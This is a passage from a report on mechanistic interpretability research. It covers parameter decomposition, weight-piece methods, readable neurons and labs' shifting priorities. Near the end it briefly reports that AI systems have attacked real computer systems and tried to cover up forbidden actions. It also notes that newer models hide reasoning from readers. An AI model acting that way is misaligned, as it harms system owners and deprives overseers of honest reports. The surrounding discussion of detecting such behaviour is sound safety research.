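The pieces reproduce the weights well, but the supposedly unneeded ones still contribute a lot. The 12% is close to the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4 using a dictionary at one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced far more of their model at once, though the two models are too different to compare closely.

The result on splitting is the most encouraging. With half, one, two or four times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the latents available to them. The team did not report a similar test for absorption.

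Research on computations that span attention heads also progressed. In the second layer, one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix (the two matrices that determine where a head attends) together direct attention to the previous few tokens in several heads at once. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect.

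But the decomposition fails its strictest test, a search for a harmful combination of unneeded pieces to switch off. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is zero when two sets of predictions match, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. The protection against splitting depends on being able to switch off unneeded pieces safely, and so does the hope of combining explanations of single prompts into an explanation of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every possible attack, since an attacker can exploit interference that never matters in practice, but they have no satisfactory rule for how much it should survive.

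They also tried a practical task, editing the model by hand so that it would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. Changing one piece's output was enough. Here too, a simple baseline did better with enough data: a small adjustment to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, worked better and had fewer side effects. Trained on only 10, it disturbed unrelated text more than the hand edit did. The team had picked a task that suited its method, so this is a modest success at best.

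### The old approach with weights in place of activations?

In a comment on Sharkey's essay, the researcher Adam Shai rewrote part of its argument for parameter decomposition as an argument for "Activation Decomposition". The result sounded much like existing work, and Shai asked why decomposing parameters should be so fundamentally different from decomposing activations. Sharkey answered that the essay had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm. The method's inventors designed it to fix the problems of dictionaries, so some resemblance was expected, but Sharkey thought it would reduce confusion about what features are.

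Another reader asked what happens if researchers explain many of the pieces but are left with a large one they can't explain, which would be the weight version of dark matter. The remainder is small in the four-layer model, but the gap between 12% and 82% in the table suggests that the unneeded pieces have taken over some of its role.

Later work makes Shai's objection stronger. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026) trained the method of Bushnaq and colleagues on one weight matrix in each of three models. They then showed a language model four passages that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing scores 0.20.

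| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Cao and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The older method may have been at a disadvantage, because this is a rival team's test and the method normally takes apart all of a model's matrices together. But when Cao and colleagues tried settings more favourable to it, its scores on the two larger models stayed near chance.

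Their own method works better because it uses activations again. It trains a sparse dictionary on them and uses each latent as the on-off switch for one weight piece. They point out that a transcoder is a special case of this scheme. They left out the requirements that the pieces add up to the weights and that unneeded pieces can be switched off in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests. But those requirements were the reason to expect less splitting. The dictionary is a BatchTopK one, a type that showed absorption in the toy experiments of Chanin and colleagues. So the version that currently works on larger models is also the most likely to have the old problems.

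### Were the neurons readable after all?

Nick Cammarata, who like Sharkey works at Goodfire, thinks the field may have been solving the wrong problem. In an October 2026 essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he argues that superposition did not cause polysemantic neurons in the early models. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers long cited it as a case of arbitrary mixing, but Cammarata thinks it detects a pointed shape they share.

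*AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times) reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. With newer AI tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. A preliminary check of the larger Qwen3-32B found one for about 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Mowshowitz warns against comparing 90% directly with 1.7%. According to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (IBTimes UK), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the definition of a single meaning is too loose and still considers several of the examples polysemantic.

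If Cammarata is right, polysemantic neurons were poor evidence for superposition, but superposition could still be common. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons writing into a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, so their output directions have to overlap even if every neuron has only one function.

Another way to get readable parts is to change how the network is trained, an option listed in "Toy Models of Superposition". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied models with few connections. They had a language model describe when each weight matters, then checked the description on new text. A single short description worked for only 12% to 31% of the weights, though this was a larger share than in ordinary models.

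### Keeping several models

Perhaps researchers should stop expecting to settle on one picture. They could instead practice what Weisberg calls multiple-models idealization, keeping directions, manifolds and weight pieces indefinitely and using each for a different purpose. Applying this category to interpretability is this report's own idea, but it fits much current practice. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide by an outside commentator, describes researchers as having "abandoned the hope of One True Technique".

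The best argument for this reading is that each tool has done something that the others do badly. If researchers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples, a single direction may be all they need, as with harmful intent. Dictionaries help when researchers don't know what to look for. A group of ten latents led Gurnee and colleagues to the character-count curve, and treating the count as a curve then made the calculation much simpler to describe. With weight pieces, researchers can follow a computation across attention heads, which has been difficult with activation-based methods.

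But a varied toolbox counts as multiple-models idealization only if the goals conflict. Goals do conflict within dictionaries, where a setting that reduces absorption can increase hedging. It is less clear that the larger pictures conflict. In the revised superposition hypothesis of Engels and colleagues, a direction is a one-dimensional feature, so one model could include both directions and manifolds.

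People can also use this reading to excuse failure. After dictionaries lost to linear probes, for example, they could say that detection was never the dictionaries' purpose. To avoid this, researchers would have to state what each model is for, and where it works, before testing it. A latent for words beginning with S would come with an estimate of how many such words it misses. Bushnaq and colleagues' version of parameter decomposition would, for now, be limited to small models and attacks of about 20 steps. Weather forecasters can safely use incompatible models because they can check them all against the next day's weather. Interpretability researchers have few common tests like that, so the comparison on harmful prompts matters more than the task itself.

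Some disagreements also have factual answers whatever the purpose, such as whether Llama 3.1 8B adds months by rotating around a circle.

### Where the effort goes now

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team said it would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and it called on other researchers to join. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. Joshua Engels, who is part of this change of direction, had found several of the anomalies while leading the work on circular features and dark matter.

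Anthropic's team has made a similar change. For years its main aim was to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also studies how models think and generalize, at several levels of abstraction.

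Lindsey gives mostly practical reasons. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. People who read only the output may therefore miss problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

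Anthropic could have made this change even if decomposition had been going well, so it is only weak evidence of a stall. DeepMind's change is stronger evidence because it followed the team's own disappointing results. Neither change is much evidence for or against superposition as an account of how models store features.

Goodfire still works on decomposing whole models, and Bushnaq and colleagues plan to extend their method to larger ones. But Goodfire has also taken on more practical work. In November 2026 OpenAI chose it as one of four outside assessors, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire's researchers will examine the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs.
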